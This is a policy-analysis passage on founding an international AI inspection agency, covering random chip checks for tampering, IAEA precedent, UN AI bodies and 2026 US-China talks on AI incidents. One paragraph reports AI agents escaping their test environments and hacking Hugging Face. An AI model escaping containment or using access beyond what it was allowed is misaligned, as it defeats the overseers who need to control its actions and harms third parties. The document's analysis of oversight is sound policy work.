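The trade-off between detecting cheating and exposing secrets may be less severe for AI than for weapons. Belfield suggests that inspectors could visit a data centre just to check whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring devices on a random selection of chips. If a company has tampered with a share p of its chips and the inspectors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one is

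1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of chips with tampering | Chance of detection, 100 checked | Chance of detection, 500 checked |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 99.4 percent | Almost 100 percent |
| 1 percent | 63 percent | 99.3 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 10 percent | 39 percent |

A frontier training run needs many chips, so serious cheating would probably fall in the upper rows of the table. The inspectors would not have to see any of the company's work. But this method only covers declared chips, so a government could leave a data centre off the list, as Iraq hid its enrichment work, though the centre's electricity use might reveal it.

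Checking hardware also can't tell inspectors whether a model is dangerous. They would have to test the model itself, which would give the company and its government more to fear from a leak. Belfield admits that the plan would be less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, reduced the need for concentrated computing power. Algorithms have kept improving quickly, so inspectors are likely to learn less from the hardware each year.

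#### Speed and stakes

The IAEA adopted its model inspection agreement in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding by Belfield's count. Belfield expects a new generation of frontier AI models every one to two years. At the IAEA's pace, six to thirteen generations would appear before an AI agency had a full inspection system. Starting with modest tasks makes an agency easier to found, but it is a poor plan if the main danger comes early.

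A crisis could speed up agreement on an AI agency. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe's history of early nuclear diplomacy found that between 1944 and 1951, the shock of the bomb led governments to seriously consider proposals that would normally have seemed naive. The opportunity passed without an agreement. This is a good argument for drafting a charter in advance, even one that no great power would sign today.

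The stakes are also likely to be higher than in health or trade. A lasting lead in AI might be worth more to a great power than anything it would lose by obstructing an agency. But the potential losses are shared. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Security Council in September 2026, "We could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*). A government that believed this would have reason to accept limits on its own companies if its rival did the same, unless it was more afraid of coming second.

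#### Few players

Belfield argues that international rules could focus on the five to ten largest companies, which makes a bargain look manageable. Mitchell noted that the ozone treaty was easier to enforce for a similar reason.

The same concentration of most frontier AI in the United States and China gives each an effective veto, whatever the charter provides. No vote could put inspectors inside an American or Chinese data centre if that government refused. Under the tanker treaty, port states could enforce the rules when flag states were indifferent, but an AI agency would have no other countries to turn to if the United States or China did not cooperate.

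Both arguments are sound, but they apply at different stages. Having few players makes a deal easier to monitor once the powers want one, but does little to make them want it. Boudreaux and colleagues believe that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. They expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of what would make their competition stable. If that is right, the first bargain will probably cover dangers from third parties or accidents and exclude the powers' own most advanced work.

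### How the powers have behaved

The UN has created two bodies for AI, neither of which can carry out inspections. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting, which CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes as a forum on safety, the needs of developing countries and how national rules fit together. The second body is a scientific panel of 40 members, co-chaired by one member from a developed country and one from a developing country, according to Radio Rebelde's *Artificial Intelligence Joins UN Agenda as a Global Governance Priority*.

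The United States opposed even the UN's AI panel. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that a week later the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI". But Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported that the government was still talking to allies about joint responses to certain national security threats.

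Because the Assembly decides by majority vote, one great power could not block the panel by voting against it. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by September the panel had published an account of how AI agents built by OpenAI escaped from their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the panel studies and reports, which takes much less cooperation from governments than inspecting data centres would.

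On 23 September 2026 the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI. France, which had called the meeting, wanted common rules within the UN and stronger safeguards. Britain promised to seek a single set of global standards when it chairs the G20 group of large economies next year. Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Russia's delegate also had reservations, saying that each state should decide its own controls and that any dialogue must rest on consensus, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report by 尚 and 谭 (2026) for the Chinese state news agency.

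Unlike the United States, China does not object to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). China has also backed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which launched in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 states. The American position makes the United States unlikely to join, so the organisation might spread technology and set standards among its members but could not check the largest AI companies.

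#### Obstruction or rivalry

A state can prevent an AI agency from being created or make sure that it starts out weak. American officials say openly that they want no global governance of AI. It is much less certain that the other powers would accept a strong agency. France and Britain want common rules, but Russia prefers national control, and China risks little by supporting UN oversight while the United States is opposed. Some governments may be content to let the United States take the blame, as some probably were over biological weapons in 2001. A concrete offer to admit foreign inspectors to Chinese data centres would be far better evidence of China's intentions than speeches at the UN.

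The two powers are also competing over who writes the rules. In June 2026 the United States held the second summit of Pax Silica, its own partnership of market economies, while China was preparing to launch its organisation in Shanghai. This could be a contest over forums, like the earlier one over patents, but the current US administration seems to object to binding rules as well as to who would write them. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that the declaration Washington presented at the summit urged governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction. If rivalry were the whole explanation, Washington would presumably be promoting strict rules in a forum it controlled.

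#### The incident channel

The United States has been more willing to deal with China directly. China's commerce ministry said the two sides held their first dialogue on AI in September, during trade talks in New York, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reported that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, wanted the two governments to agree on how to handle the main risks, including runaway AI agents and attacks by non-state groups. Neither government wants these dangers, so they are where one would look for a bargain, based on Boudreaux and colleagues' account of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

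Trump and Xi ended their Washington summit on 25 September without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Late that night the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

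Bessent later said he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. But according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

The next session was due in November, but it is unclear whether it took place. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next AI dialogue as scheduled for that month. The two presidents had met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and BigGo Finance reported that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. If so, Trump's position had shifted somewhat since September, but the report gives little detail and does not explain what the guardrails are. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) describes a plan to work towards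 "strategic stability" between the two countries. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

The channel could be the start of a bargain, but so far neither side has committed to much. Either government can refuse to answer a hotline, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when he declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A duty to report incidents by a fixed deadline, like the one governments already have to the WHO for serious outbreaks, would be a stronger sign of a bargain.
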